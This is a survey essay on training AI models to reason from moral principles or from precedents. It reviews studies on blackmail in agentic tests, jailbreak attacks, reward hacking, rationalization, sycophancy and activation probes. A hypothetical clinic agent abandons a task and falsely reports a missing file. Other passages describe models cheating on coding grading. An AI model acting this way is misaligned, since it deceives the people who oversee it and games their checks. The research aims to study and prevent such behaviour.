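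The most efficient data consisted of conversations in which a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave her careful advice. The assistant never faced the dilemma itself and had no tools.

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, right action with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
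| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on advice also carried over better to other situations. The model trained on advice did best overall among those that Kutasov and colleagues compared on a broader automated test of misbehaviour. Training on a test, by contrast, can improve the score while making it uninformative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies of the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

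Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two seems to work best. The advice data itself consists of cases. Each conversation contains a particular user's problem, a verdict, and the reasons for it, so the data resembles a casuist's collection. The result therefore should not be taken to show that frameworks work better than cases.

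Kutasov and colleagues used principles to produce those cases. They divided the constitution into sections and had Claude write a dilemma for each, such as a copyright dispute about AI-generated content. Claude improved the dilemma, drafted a response, and then rewrote the response with the relevant section in view. Without the rewriting step, the rate of harmful actions after training was 19% rather than about 1%, hardly better than with no training. Claude had already been instructed to follow the constitution when it wrote the drafts, so they presumably contained verdicts and some reasons too. The quality of the reasons therefore seems to have mattered a great deal.

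The experiment with near-copies doesn't quite isolate the effect of reasons either, because the added instructions probably changed both what the assistant did and how it explained itself. In one published excerpt, the assistant decides to document the situation, object to an unfair measure of its performance and raise the matter through proper channels. In an excerpt generated without the instructions, the assistant concentrates on its task and also does nothing wrong, so both count as the right action. A stricter test would keep the actions identical and vary only the explanations. DiSorbo and colleagues' training with and without explanations came closer to that, with mixed results.

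Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The stories are also cases, with the advantage that a narrator can describe what a character considered before acting.

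### Detailed codes against short codes with cases

More detailed rules led to worse results in another experiment, on deliberative alignment, a training method OpenAI introduced in 2024 for its o-series reasoning models. The model receives a request with the relevant safety rules, reasons about how they apply, and answers. Another model scores the results, and the developer discards the poor ones. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers without the rules, so that it has to learn to recall and apply them unaided.

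In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether this works for small open models, and whether the rules should be detailed. They wrote a long safety code covering twelve kinds of harm, modelled on OpenAI's Model Spec. The alternative was a very short code that advised, for example, reflecting on social norms and the law, accompanied by a few illustrative cases. They used each version to generate reasoning about the same 500 or so harmful requests and fine-tuned two models on the results. They also trained the models to refuse those requests without any reasoning.

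The table gives the percentage of harmful test requests that each model obeyed. A and B are two kinds of attack that disguise a request to get past a model's safeguards.

| Model and test | No safety training | Refusals only | Detailed code | Short code and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no attack | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, attack A | 44.4 | 37.1 | 38.0 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, attack B | 19.4 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 12.2 |
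| Deepthought 8B, no attack | 6.2 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Deepthought 8B, attack A | 84.0 | 51.4 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Deepthought 8B, attack B | 48.7 | 6.1 | 39.7 | 31.1 |

The short code with cases beat the detailed code in every row, though sometimes by very little. Training on bare refusals looks even better in most rows, but it made the models refuse many harmless requests. The short code with cases caused far fewer of these refusals. Llama answered 88.0% of a set of safe requests before training on the short code with cases and 85.2% after. The detailed code made the models less helpful than the short code with cases did.

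Putting the codes in the prompt instead of the training data had much worse side effects. It made all the models less helpful on safe requests. Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list of harms makes a model react to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. Putting the codes in the prompt also made Llama 3 8B less safe under attack A, where compliance rose from 44.4% with no code to 72.2% with the short code and cases and 78.3% with the detailed code.

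Jin and colleagues interpret their results as favouring cases over rigid rules. But they compared a long code without cases to a short code with some cases, so the detail may have hurt, the cases may have helped, or both. To find out, they would also need to test a long code with cases and a short code without them. The study supports combining a short code with cases, and a developer who does this is still using a framework, though a brief one.

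This seems to conflict with the finding by Li and colleagues that subrules improve on bare rules. Model size may explain some of the difference, since 8 billion parameters is a quarter of what Li and colleagues used, and small models have difficulty with long instructions. Berlin and Swanda likewise found that a small model handled their long documents worse than large ones did. The harms also differ. A model that sorts millions of unpredictable requests will receive many that its list doesn't cover, whereas the email agents faced variations on a problem that their five rules covered.

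Jin and colleagues then replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Their method, case-augmented deliberative alignment, gives a reward of −1 for obeying a harmful request, 0 for refusing without reasoning, and 1 for refusing with reasoning. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much. After training, Llama obeyed 20.4% of requests under attack A and answered 89.1% of the safe ones. Both results were better than before training. They did not train a version with the detailed code in the same way, so the improvement does not settle the dispute between codes and cases. The model also gets the same reward for a reasoned refusal whether or not the reasoning is sound, although they found that the reasoning was generally reasonable when the verdict was right.

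### Training a model to follow one theory

A developer could also try to train a model to reason by a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and hope that it applies the theory to new cases. An and Du (2025) tried this in *MoralReason* with Qwen3-4B, a very small model. They took two-option dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed and had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist. They selected dilemmas on which the three theories did not all give the same verdict, trained Qwen3-4B on 119 of them and tested it on 50 others. The test prompt did not mention any theory.

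The reward gave the model 3 points for choosing the action that matched the theory and deducted 1 point for choosing the other. It also gave 0.3 points for each word from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points.

An and Du report that the score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the score for deontology from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics never improved on the starting score of 0.586. The score for a theory is exp(s/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all three theories, where s is roughly the share of verdicts that match the theory and τ is a constant. The scores are therefore not percentages of matching verdicts, and a small τ exaggerates the differences between theories. Here τ must be below about 0.24, because the shares can differ by at most 1. If τ were 0.1, the untrained model's apparently strong preference for virtue ethics would be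 a lead of only 10 percentage points, and the trained model's lead for utilitarianism over deontology would be 42 points.

An increase of that size would still be a real change in behaviour on dilemmas the model had not seen, but it is less clear that the model learned a theory. Claude's utilitarian verdicts favoured the second of the two listed actions 41.3% of the time, and its deontological verdicts only 25.1%. When the theories disagree, the second action is therefore often the utilitarian one, and a model could score well by learning to choose it. An and Du also used the test scores to choose the best point in training. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then got worse.

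The points for vocabulary are also a problem. An and Du capped them low enough that a model could not gain by choosing the wrong action and using the right words, but a model can still earn them by picking an action without reasoning about it and then writing "greatest good" above it.

### Reciting a rule without applying it

Documents about a spec are useful only if a model acts on what it learns from them. Saka (2026) tested this in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, using simple hidden rules about sets of three whole numbers. In one condition, Saka trained Qwen3-8B twenty times on the sentence stating the rule. The model could then recite the rule perfectly, but it scored at chance (0.50, where 1 is perfect) when judging which new sets satisfied the rule.

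In the other condition, Saka put the rule in the prompt, recorded the model's judgments on many sets of numbers, and used these labelled cases to train the model to give the same judgments without the rule. After training, the model scored 0.86, almost as high as the 0.88 it scored with the rule in the prompt.

A rule about numbers has no purpose, no exceptions and no conflicts with other rules, so this was an easy test, and the failure of the text is more striking for that reason. But the test repeated one sentence, which is not how models are trained on a constitution. Li and colleagues used varied documents and followed them with examples. The labelled cases also worked only because the model judged well with the rule in the prompt. On a real legal task, choosing the correct holding of a cited case, training on the model's own labels did not help, while training on 1,024 correct labels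 raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 77.5%.

Baines and colleagues ran a test closer to practice, using an invented shipping world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. The clerk follows a charter that sets which crews qualify and which take precedence, for example the crew with the fewest voyages that year. Cost is not a factor. They trained models on documents about the whole charter and then on examples that required only five of its seven clauses. The models learned those five perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B.

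Even this partial success depended partly on cases. Many of the documents included worked examples of a clerk applying a clause to particular crews. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples of the two undemonstrated clauses with the same amount of general description, the benefit shrank in both models.

Demonstrating some rules can make a model follow others less often. Baines and colleagues also invented a programming language, "Python 4", and trained models on documents about eight of its rules. Before training on any code examples, GLM-4.5-Air followed four of the rules in 74.6% of tests. After fine-tuning on examples that used only the other four, it followed the first four in 49.6%. A clinic that trains its agent on twenty policies and demonstrates only the common ones should test the rare ones separately, because the agent may now follow them less often.

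### A few contrary examples

Real training data contains mistakes, such as records of decisions that staff made in a hurry or for a bad reason, so it matters how much contrary evidence a trained norm can withstand.

In the shipping world, Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on the charter documents and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk chose a cheaper crew against the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. A model trained instead on documents in favour of profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% when 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

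The cheese experiment helps explain this. 98% of its examples fitted both motives, so only the 164 contrary examples could distinguish between them, and all of those supported the same one. Something similar happened in the prompts that Yao and colleagues tested, where the labels on a few precedents had more influence than an instruction to apply the written criteria.

Documents offer some protection against contrary examples. When Baines and colleagues added 2% contrary examples to the email-agent experiment, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. With 20% contrary examples, the model with the documents did as badly as one with no safety training.

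Asking the model about its rules would not have revealed the change. The clerk that had switched to the cheapest crew could still recall the charter, and its answers in conversation endorsed the charter about as often as those of the clerk that followed it.

### When training rewards breaking the rules

Developers usually finish training with a large amount of reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, and results differ on whether models keep their norms afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents persisted, although the reinforcement learning in that experiment rewarded harmless behaviour. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) also reports lasting gains from rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios.

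In its March study, OpenAI first trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 stories and articles about AIs that behave well, and another copy on the same number about AIs that behave badly. It then trained both on ordinary reasoning and coding tasks, with no safety training. On realistic tests with tools, the two copies ended up behaving about equally well. This result is discouraging for training on stories, but the documents did not discuss a spec, and OpenAI lists training on a spec among the things still to try.

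In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (November 2026) tested a harder case, in which later training rewards behaviour that the model's constitution forbids. They wrote a constitution with five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on documents about the constitution, then on examples, and then by reinforcement learning with an AI judge. Next they rewarded the model for breaking the rules, using one set of tasks that rewarded it for answering harmful requests when they came in a particular style, and another of coding problems that it could pass by cheating.

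The constitution delayed the harmful answers but did not prevent them. After 60 steps of training, the original model answered 82% of harmful requests in that style, up from 8%, and the models with a constitution answered 60%. After 120 steps, their rate was nearly as high as the original model's. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other requests held their rate to 65%. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm learned about as slowly as the others, so the delay did not come from that rule in particular.

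The models with a constitution also learned to cheat on coding problems. But they gamed the grading about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks unlike those in the training. The constitution had more influence where the rewards had not directly contradicted it.

Khursheed and colleagues compared three versions of the constitution. One gave no reasons for its rules, one stated that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from America's interests. Which version a model was trained on made little difference to how harmful it became. This may not contradict the finding by Li and colleagues that reasons prevent policy misuse, because the reasons were of a different kind. The third constitution's reason for forbidding models to help people cause harm is that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which doesn't explain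 what is wrong with harm or help a model tell which requests are harmful. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The constitution changed how the models reasoned before giving a harmful answer. In 92% of such answers, the models trained on it argued that their rules did not cover the request, in one case because the weapon was "just a small weapon". After training with the same rewards, the original model argued this way in 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification.

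## Rationalization: reasons that follow the verdict

A model that justifies helping with a weapon by calling it "just a small weapon" is still citing its rules. Howe and Carroll (2025) observed the same pattern in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained a small model towards one behaviour and then gave it a written constitution requiring the opposite, and the model distorted the constitution's meaning to fit the behaviour. In both experiments, training had largely settled the verdict, and the model produced reasons to support it.

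A person can reasonably reach a verdict before finding the reasons for it. Reflective equilibrium allows someone who is sure of their judgment about a case to revise a principle that conflicts with that judgment, and an experienced nurse may see that something is wrong well before she can say why. The verdict is a problem when it comes from something she would not accept as a reason, such as the patient's race or her own wish to go home. A colleague can then learn little from her stated reasons about what she will do next time, and refuting them will not change her decision.

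### Arguing backwards at the clinic

Suppose the clinic's busy staff gave their agent poor ratings whenever it forwarded a message, and it learned to avoid forwarding. So it is inclined to tell the wife that nothing in her care needs to change.

If the agent reasons from a framework, it can pick a theory that suits this answer, for example by arguing as a utilitarian that people will avoid HIV tests if the clinic acts on their results. It can keep Beauchamp and Childress's four principles and give the husband's autonomy more weight than his wife's. It can also narrow the duty to protect patients to the risks they ask about, much as the email agents in Li and colleagues' experiments reinterpreted their safety policy. People have defended moves like these in good faith in other cases, and the agent can make any of them without mentioning the poor ratings.

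If the agent reasons from cases, it can cite the decision to keep the pregnancy secret and leave out the tuberculosis case. If someone brings up the tuberculosis case, it can reply that the decision there concerned airborne infections. Pascal complained about the first trick, which is to choose a convenient authority. The second is harder to catch because the agent does cite the awkward precedent but describes it in a convenient way.

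The room for rationalization depends mostly on what somebody else has fixed beforehand. An agent that may choose its own moral theory can defend almost anything, as the trolley experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests. An agent that may choose its own precedents has similar freedom if the file contains decisions both ways. Even a single precedent can be interpreted in many ways if nobody recorded the reason for it. In a case with ten features, any of 1,023 combinations (2¹⁰ − 1) could have been the reason, though most would be implausible.

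A reviewer also needs something to check. She can search the file for similar cases the agent left out when it cites a precedent, and try a narrowed norm on other cases when it states one. For example, if the clinic must protect patients only from risks they ask about, the agent should stay silent when it notices that a patient's prescription is ten times too strong. But if the agent says only that privacy outweighs safety here, or that this case is more like the pregnancy, she has very little to check.

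Precedents probably make selective citation easier to detect, because omitted decisions are still on file, while an omitted consideration may not be written down anywhere. Written norms make inconsistency easier to detect. The clinic gets neither benefit if it lets the agent choose its materials and skip the explanation.

In Chen and Zhang's procedure, the model sees each precedent's decision while it judges whether the precedent is relevant, so a model that already leans towards one verdict could mark only the supporting cases as relevant. Hiding the decisions during that step would be an easy way to guard against this.

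### The victim's name

In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) showed that people's principles can shift with a fact they consider irrelevant. They first asked 238 Californian students which facts about a victim should matter when deciding whether to harm one person for a greater good. Of the students, 87% said race should not matter, and the same share said this about nationality.

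Uhlmann and his co-authors then told 88 students about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. In one version the victim was called Tyrone Payton and the 100 people belonged to the New York Philharmonic. In the other he was Chip Ellsworth III and they belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students judged the action and rated general statements, such as "We should never violate certain core principles". The researchers combined these ratings into a measure of how far each student favoured consequentialism, the view that consequences determine what is right. Politically liberal students favoured consequentialism more when the victim was Chip. More conservative students answered about the same way in both versions.

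The pattern held in a second experiment, in which 176 people read about throwing an injured man off an overcrowded lifeboat and only his name varied. Of those asked, 92% said they would have given the same answers about a man of another race.

The liberals' answers could reflect a principle rather than a bias if they believed that past injustice gives a Black victim a stronger claim. To check, the researchers gave 38 students both trolley stories, one after the other. All of them said that race should not count, and their scores for the two stories were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.98. But liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject the sacrifice in both stories, while those who read about Chip first were more favourable to it in both. The first victim's name seems to have influenced the principle they then applied to both stories.

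This matters for testing an agent. If the clinic shows its agent two versions of a message in one conversation, the agent may give matching verdicts because it remembers the first, and the clinic will miss a bias that affects real patients, whose messages arrive separately. But the evidence is thin, because the sample was small and the analysis appears to count each student's two nearly identical answers as independent evidence.

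Conservatives also showed a bias when 144 students read about military attacks in Iraq that killed civilians as a side effect. They accepted the deaths more readily when American forces killed Iraqi civilians than when insurgents killed American civilians. This is weaker evidence of rationalization because the attackers changed along with the victims. Someone who thought the American side had the better cause could consistently accept one attack and condemn the other.

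In the last experiment, the researchers tried to create the preference themselves by having 92 students unscramble sentences containing words about either patriotism or multiculturalism. Students who had seen the patriotic words favoured the American attack more than the other students did (4.17 against 3.59 on a seven-point scale), but the two groups did not differ reliably on the insurgents' attack. The interaction was only just significant (p = 0.05), and experiments that use a few words to prime people's attitudes have often failed to replicate, so the main evidence comes from varying the victims' names.

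### Expertise and reflection

Philosophers disagree about whether people trained to work with principles do better. According to Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *instability of philosophers judgments* (2011), Jonathan Weinberg and Stephen Stich doubt that philosophers' verdicts on imaginary cases are better grounded than other people's, while Timothy Williamson thinks they may be.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this by giving moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some scenarios concerned the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of doing good even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The order affected the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts. It also substantially affected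 which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

For example, a philosopher might read about pushing a man in front of a trolley and condemn it, then read about diverting the trolley so that it kills a man on another track and condemn that too because it seems similar. The doctrine of double effect would distinguish the two cases, so she would reject the doctrine when the questionnaire asks about it. Had she read about the diversion first, she might have accepted it, condemned the push and endorsed the doctrine. The order of the cases influenced her view of the doctrine, though she would never give that order as a reason for her view. This isn't motivated reasoning in the usual sense, because she did not want any particular answer.

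In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider different variants of the scenario. The effects of order and wording were no smaller for these participants, or for philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue. Considering variants is part of Campbell and Kumar's method for resolving inconsistent verdicts, so a general reminder to do it is evidently not enough. A stricter procedure that made people write down each variant and justify every difference in their verdicts might still work.

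People's sense of which cases are alike can also be biased. In a 2007 study by Eileen Braman and Thomas Nelson, undergraduates and law students judged how closely earlier cases resembled a discrimination dispute. The participants' opinions on the policy at stake affected how similar they found the cases. A reasoner can therefore cite a convenient precedent sincerely, because she sees it as more similar.

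### Reasons before and after the answer

If a model's reasons determine its verdict, the reasons it writes before answering should resemble the ones it gives afterwards. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. More than 50 models each reasoned before deciding in one condition and decided before explaining in the other. Another model sorted their reasons into eight consequentialist types, such as saving the most lives, and eight deontological ones, such as treating everyone as equal.

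Scores ranged from −1, for entirely deontological reasons, to 1, for entirely consequentialist ones. The average was 0.05 when models reasoned before answering and 0.23 when they explained their answers afterwards. Since 0.05 is about an even split, the claim in the paper's abstract that reasoning before the answer tends to favour deontology holds only in comparison with the later explanations.

The decisions changed as well. When the groups differed in size, models saved the larger one 79% of the time if they reasoned first and 64% if they decided first. Models that decided first therefore talked more about consequences but saved fewer lives. We would expect this if they chose on some other basis, such as a preference for doctors over criminals, and then looked for a respectable justification. But some of the decisions differed depending on whether the models reasoned first, so some of the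 change in reasons may be appropriate. Separating these two explanations would require comparing reasons for the same decision.

Samway and colleagues' classification of reasons is also debatable. They count saving someone for their past contributions as consequentialist, although rewarding people for what they have already done is closer to giving them what they deserve. Reasoning before answering does not always push models towards deontology. In five of six pairs, a model trained to reason at length gave more consequentialist reasons than a similar ordinary model that was only told to think first.

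Across models, the types of reason written before a decision correlated more strongly than those given afterwards with how often the model saved the larger group. An explanation that a clinic requests after its agent has acted is therefore probably less informative than reasons the agent wrote before acting.

### Sounding like a philosopher

The other worry about a model's reasons is that they may sound equally good whatever the model does. *Reasoning or Rhetoric* measured this with the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. An AI judge placed 86% of the models' answers in the top two stages, while most adults reason at the fourth.

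The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to the 13 models' average stage, which was 5.20 when they just answered, 5.48 when they reasoned step by step, and 5.61 when they played a moral philosopher. The paper describes the philosopher prompt as invoking theory, but the prompt only assigned a role and gave the models no theory to apply. The scale also ends at 6, which left little room for scores to rise. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a framework changes how models reason, though it does suggest that a lofty tone doesn't show that a model is applying one.

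The same paper reports that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage justifications for lower-stage actions. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz might steal a drug to save his wife, either out of selfishness or out of respect for human life. The theft alone has no stage, so the mismatch depends heavily on how the AI judge interpreted the action.

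### Pressure without an argument

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without explaining why. This gave the models a reason to change their answers that had no bearing on the question. Half of these nudges pointed to the answer the dataset counted as correct and half pointed away from it. At the clinic, the equivalent would be a message ending "most privacy experts would tell her nothing".

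The table shows how often strong nudges changed the models' answers. The misleading nudges are for questions a model had answered correctly, and the helpful ones are for questions it had got wrong.

| Questions and prompt | Yielded to misleading nudges | Yielded to helpful nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, ordinary prompt | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral, ordinary prompt | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| Moral, reasoning first | 50.7% | 51.0% |
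| Moral, told to judge independently | 16.3% | 17.2% |

Telling the models to ignore outside opinion made them less likely to change their answers to moral questions, but they rejected good corrections about as often as bad ones. Reasoning before answering made them easier to sway. GPT-4o, for example, followed 34.1% of misleading moral nudges when it reasoned first and 13.1% when it did not.

Kim and Flanigan then read 250 texts in which a model had reasoned about a moral question and given in to a misleading nudge. In 81.6% the nudge had shaped the reasoning, so the argument led to the suggested answer. In another 16.0% the model argued for its original answer but gave the suggested one. A reviewer could easily catch that mismatch, but an argument shaped by the nudge looks like any other argument. On factual questions the mismatch was about twice as common, at 34.8%.

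These figures need a large caveat, because before any nudge the models got 50.3% of the moral questions right, about what they would score by guessing between the two answers. A model that cannot tell which answer the dataset counts as correct cannot accept only the helpful nudges, so we should expect it to yield to helpful and unhelpful nudges at equal rates. GPT-4o's score of only 48.6% is also odd, since the open models tested by Chakraborty and colleagues did better than chance on questions about duties from the same dataset. Something may have gone wrong when Kim and Flanigan turned the questions into a choice between two options.

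They reply that the models yielded even when confident, and on questions where at least seven of the nine agreed. But models can be confident about, and agree on, answers that the dataset counts as wrong. The study is good evidence that social pressure alone can affect a model's moral reasoning, but much weaker evidence that models cannot distinguish good moral advice from bad.

### Better advocates

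An agent should sometimes change its mind, just as a judge should listen to the lawyers. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examined how far arguments sway models. The study took 15 cases that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and had four models write arguments for each side. Twenty models or settings acted as the judge. Each judge saw the facts and one argument per side, always from different advocates.

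The experimenters assigned advocates to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if the quality of the advocacy made no difference. The table gives results for five of the judges. The first column shows how often the stronger advocate won in the most unequal pairing. The second shows how often the outcome changed when the parties and their arguments swapped places. The others show how often the judge, with and without a reminder of its original verdict, abandoned that verdict after reading an argument against it from GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate.

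| Judge | Stronger advocate won | Order changed the outcome | Changed verdict, no reminder | Changed verdict, reminded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 after the first column) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano looks the most independent in the first column, but swapping the order changed its decision more often than random choice would, so its apparent independence was probably an inability to tell the arguments apart. The reminder was a conversation in which Claude had given its verdict and a user had then argued against it, and Claude changed its mind five times as often in that setting. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

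Some of the advocates' influence was legitimate, because better legal content helped them persuade the judges. GPT-4o with a summary of the real parties' arguments beat a copy of itself without the summary in 56 to 68% of trials, depending on the judge. But the judges also responded to something that lawyers may not value. They ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their opinions are a weak standard for assessing the judges.

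Suttle and Lillis also classified the arguments, so the experiment comes close to comparing rules with cases. Submissions that opened with a precedent won more often than those that opened with the text of the law. Submissions that relied mainly on the law's purpose did worse than those that relied mainly on its text. Suttle and Lillis point out that advocates cite a strong precedent when they have one, and that these advocates often deserve to win, so the result does not show that precedents make a model easier to sway.

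Whichever side won, the judge could write an opinion about the law and the facts, and the opinion would not mention that the winner's argument came second. A court using such a judge could at least run every case with the arguments in both orders and send any case whose outcome changed to a person.

### Signs inside the model

A written argument may not show what produced it, so some researchers examine the model's internal state instead. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured option B. They called the reasoning motivated if the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present. They kept only cases where the reasoning did not mention the hint, and trained a classifier, or probe, to recognise motivated cases from the model's activations,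 the numbers it computes as it processes text.

The probe could partly distinguish motivated from unmotivated cases before the model had written any reasoning. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random motivated case higher than a random unmotivated one, was between 65% and 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, which was given the whole text.

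In one of the models, Qwen-3-8B, a probe could identify the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning and 95% at the end, but did little better than chance in the middle. The model may have stopped using the hint while it wrote its argument, then used it again to choose an answer.

A probe might succeed partly by detecting questions on which the model is unsure, since the model then has more reason to follow a hint. Following an expert's suggestion can also be sensible, and the fault here is that the explanation doesn't mention it. None of the questions were moral dilemmas. A probe with an AUC of 82% would also produce many false alarms if rationalization were rare. For now, a probe could help a clinic decide which of its agent's decisions to review first, but it could not show that any particular explanation was false.

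### Excuses in longer tasks

An agent could also rationalize through its actions and reports. Suppose the clinic asks its agent to write a program that would share patients' records with an insurer. The agent doubts that this is ethical, so it stops halfway and reports that it could not find a file it needed. It has given a technical excuse for acting on a moral verdict, so nobody else knows there is a moral objection to argue with.

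### A fair contest between the methods

None of these experiments compares reasoning from principles with reasoning from precedents under the same incentive to rationalize. Uhlmann and colleagues tested principles and Braman and Nelson tested analogies, but the two studies used different participants, subject matter and measures. Most of the model studies let the models choose their own reasons, and Howe and Carroll gave their models only a constitution.

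A fair test could begin with a panel that decides a set of cases and writes down the principles behind its decisions. One group of models would get the principles and another would get the decided cases. The experimenters would first check that both groups did equally well on new cases without any pressure, because recorded decisions pull on verdicts by themselves, as Yao and colleagues found. They would then add an incentive, such as a note that the clinic's manager prefers messages to be answered without involving a clinician, and in other runs a note that she prefers the opposite. For each method, the measure would be

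P(forward | manager prefers forwarding) − P(forward | manager prefers a direct reply).

A value of 0 would mean that the manager's preference had no effect, and the method with the lower value would allow less rationalization. The experimenters could also test how easily people can detect her influence under each method by showing them only the model's stated reasons, with any mention of the manager removed, and asking them to guess what she had wanted. The method that better limits her influence might also make any remaining influence harder to detect.

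## Combining rules and cases

A clinic usually has both principles and decided cases, as do courts and professional boards, and it can give its agent both. It is harder to decide what the agent should do when a rule conflicts with a past decision.

### Are they still two methods?

Principlism and casuistry were arguably never far apart. In their 1988 book, Jonsen and Toulmin attacked principles that hold whatever the circumstances, but Beauchamp and Childress never claimed that their principles do. Both methods also rely on judgment at the same point. A principlist who chooses between two specifications of a norm cannot always justify the choice by citing a further principle, because that principle would need another to justify it. Arras's complaint that casuists need some sense of what is relevant therefore applies to principlists too.

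Jonsen and Toulmin pointed out that children learn moral concepts from examples, but this doesn't establish the early casuists' view that moral understanding rests on cases. Geometry isn't about drawings, even though children learn the word "triangle" from them.

Defenders of casuistry and defenders of principles later moved closer together. Jonsen's *Casuistry* (1995) is subtitled "An Alternative or Complement to Principles?", and Jonsen came to accept that principles help to justify verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics*, Beauchamp and Childress eventually acknowledged that casuistry has an important role in formulating and applying principles. Gert was the main exception and kept his system sharply separate from its rivals.

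### Which one gives way?

Anyone who combines rules and cases still has to decide which have more authority. Suppose a clinic's policy lets staff reveal a diagnosis only if the patient agrees, but its file of past cases includes a decision to warn a tuberculosis patient's household even though he objected. Someone who gives the policy more authority will call that decision a mistake, while someone who gives the decision more authority will want to add an exception to the policy. They will give opposite advice about the next tuberculosis patient who refuses consent.

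Beauchamp and Childress lean towards principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat the common morality as foundational, whereas Rawls did not treat his starting judgments that way. A surprising case could lead them to rewrite a narrow rule about confidentiality, but not to give up respect for autonomy. Jonsen and Toulmin instead protected the clearest verdicts on particular cases from revision.

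In a hospital, this difference seldom matters, because hardly anyone holds a firm verdict implying that autonomy has no importance. It matters much more in software, because a program needs an instruction for cases where the policy and the file conflict. Chen and Zhang's procedure follows the labels of binding precedents, whereas the check that Yao and colleagues tested replaces any label that a model classifies as unsupported by the written policy.

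### Reflective equilibrium, step by step

Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium gives neither side permanent authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. One can set it out as a procedure:

1. Collect considered judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer.
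2. Draft principles that would explain these judgments and extend to new cases.
3. Compare these principles with rival ones, and consider the arguments and facts that bear on them.
4. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise whichever seems less credible after this reflection.
5. Repeat until everything fits. Even the firmest convictions are only "provisional fixed points".

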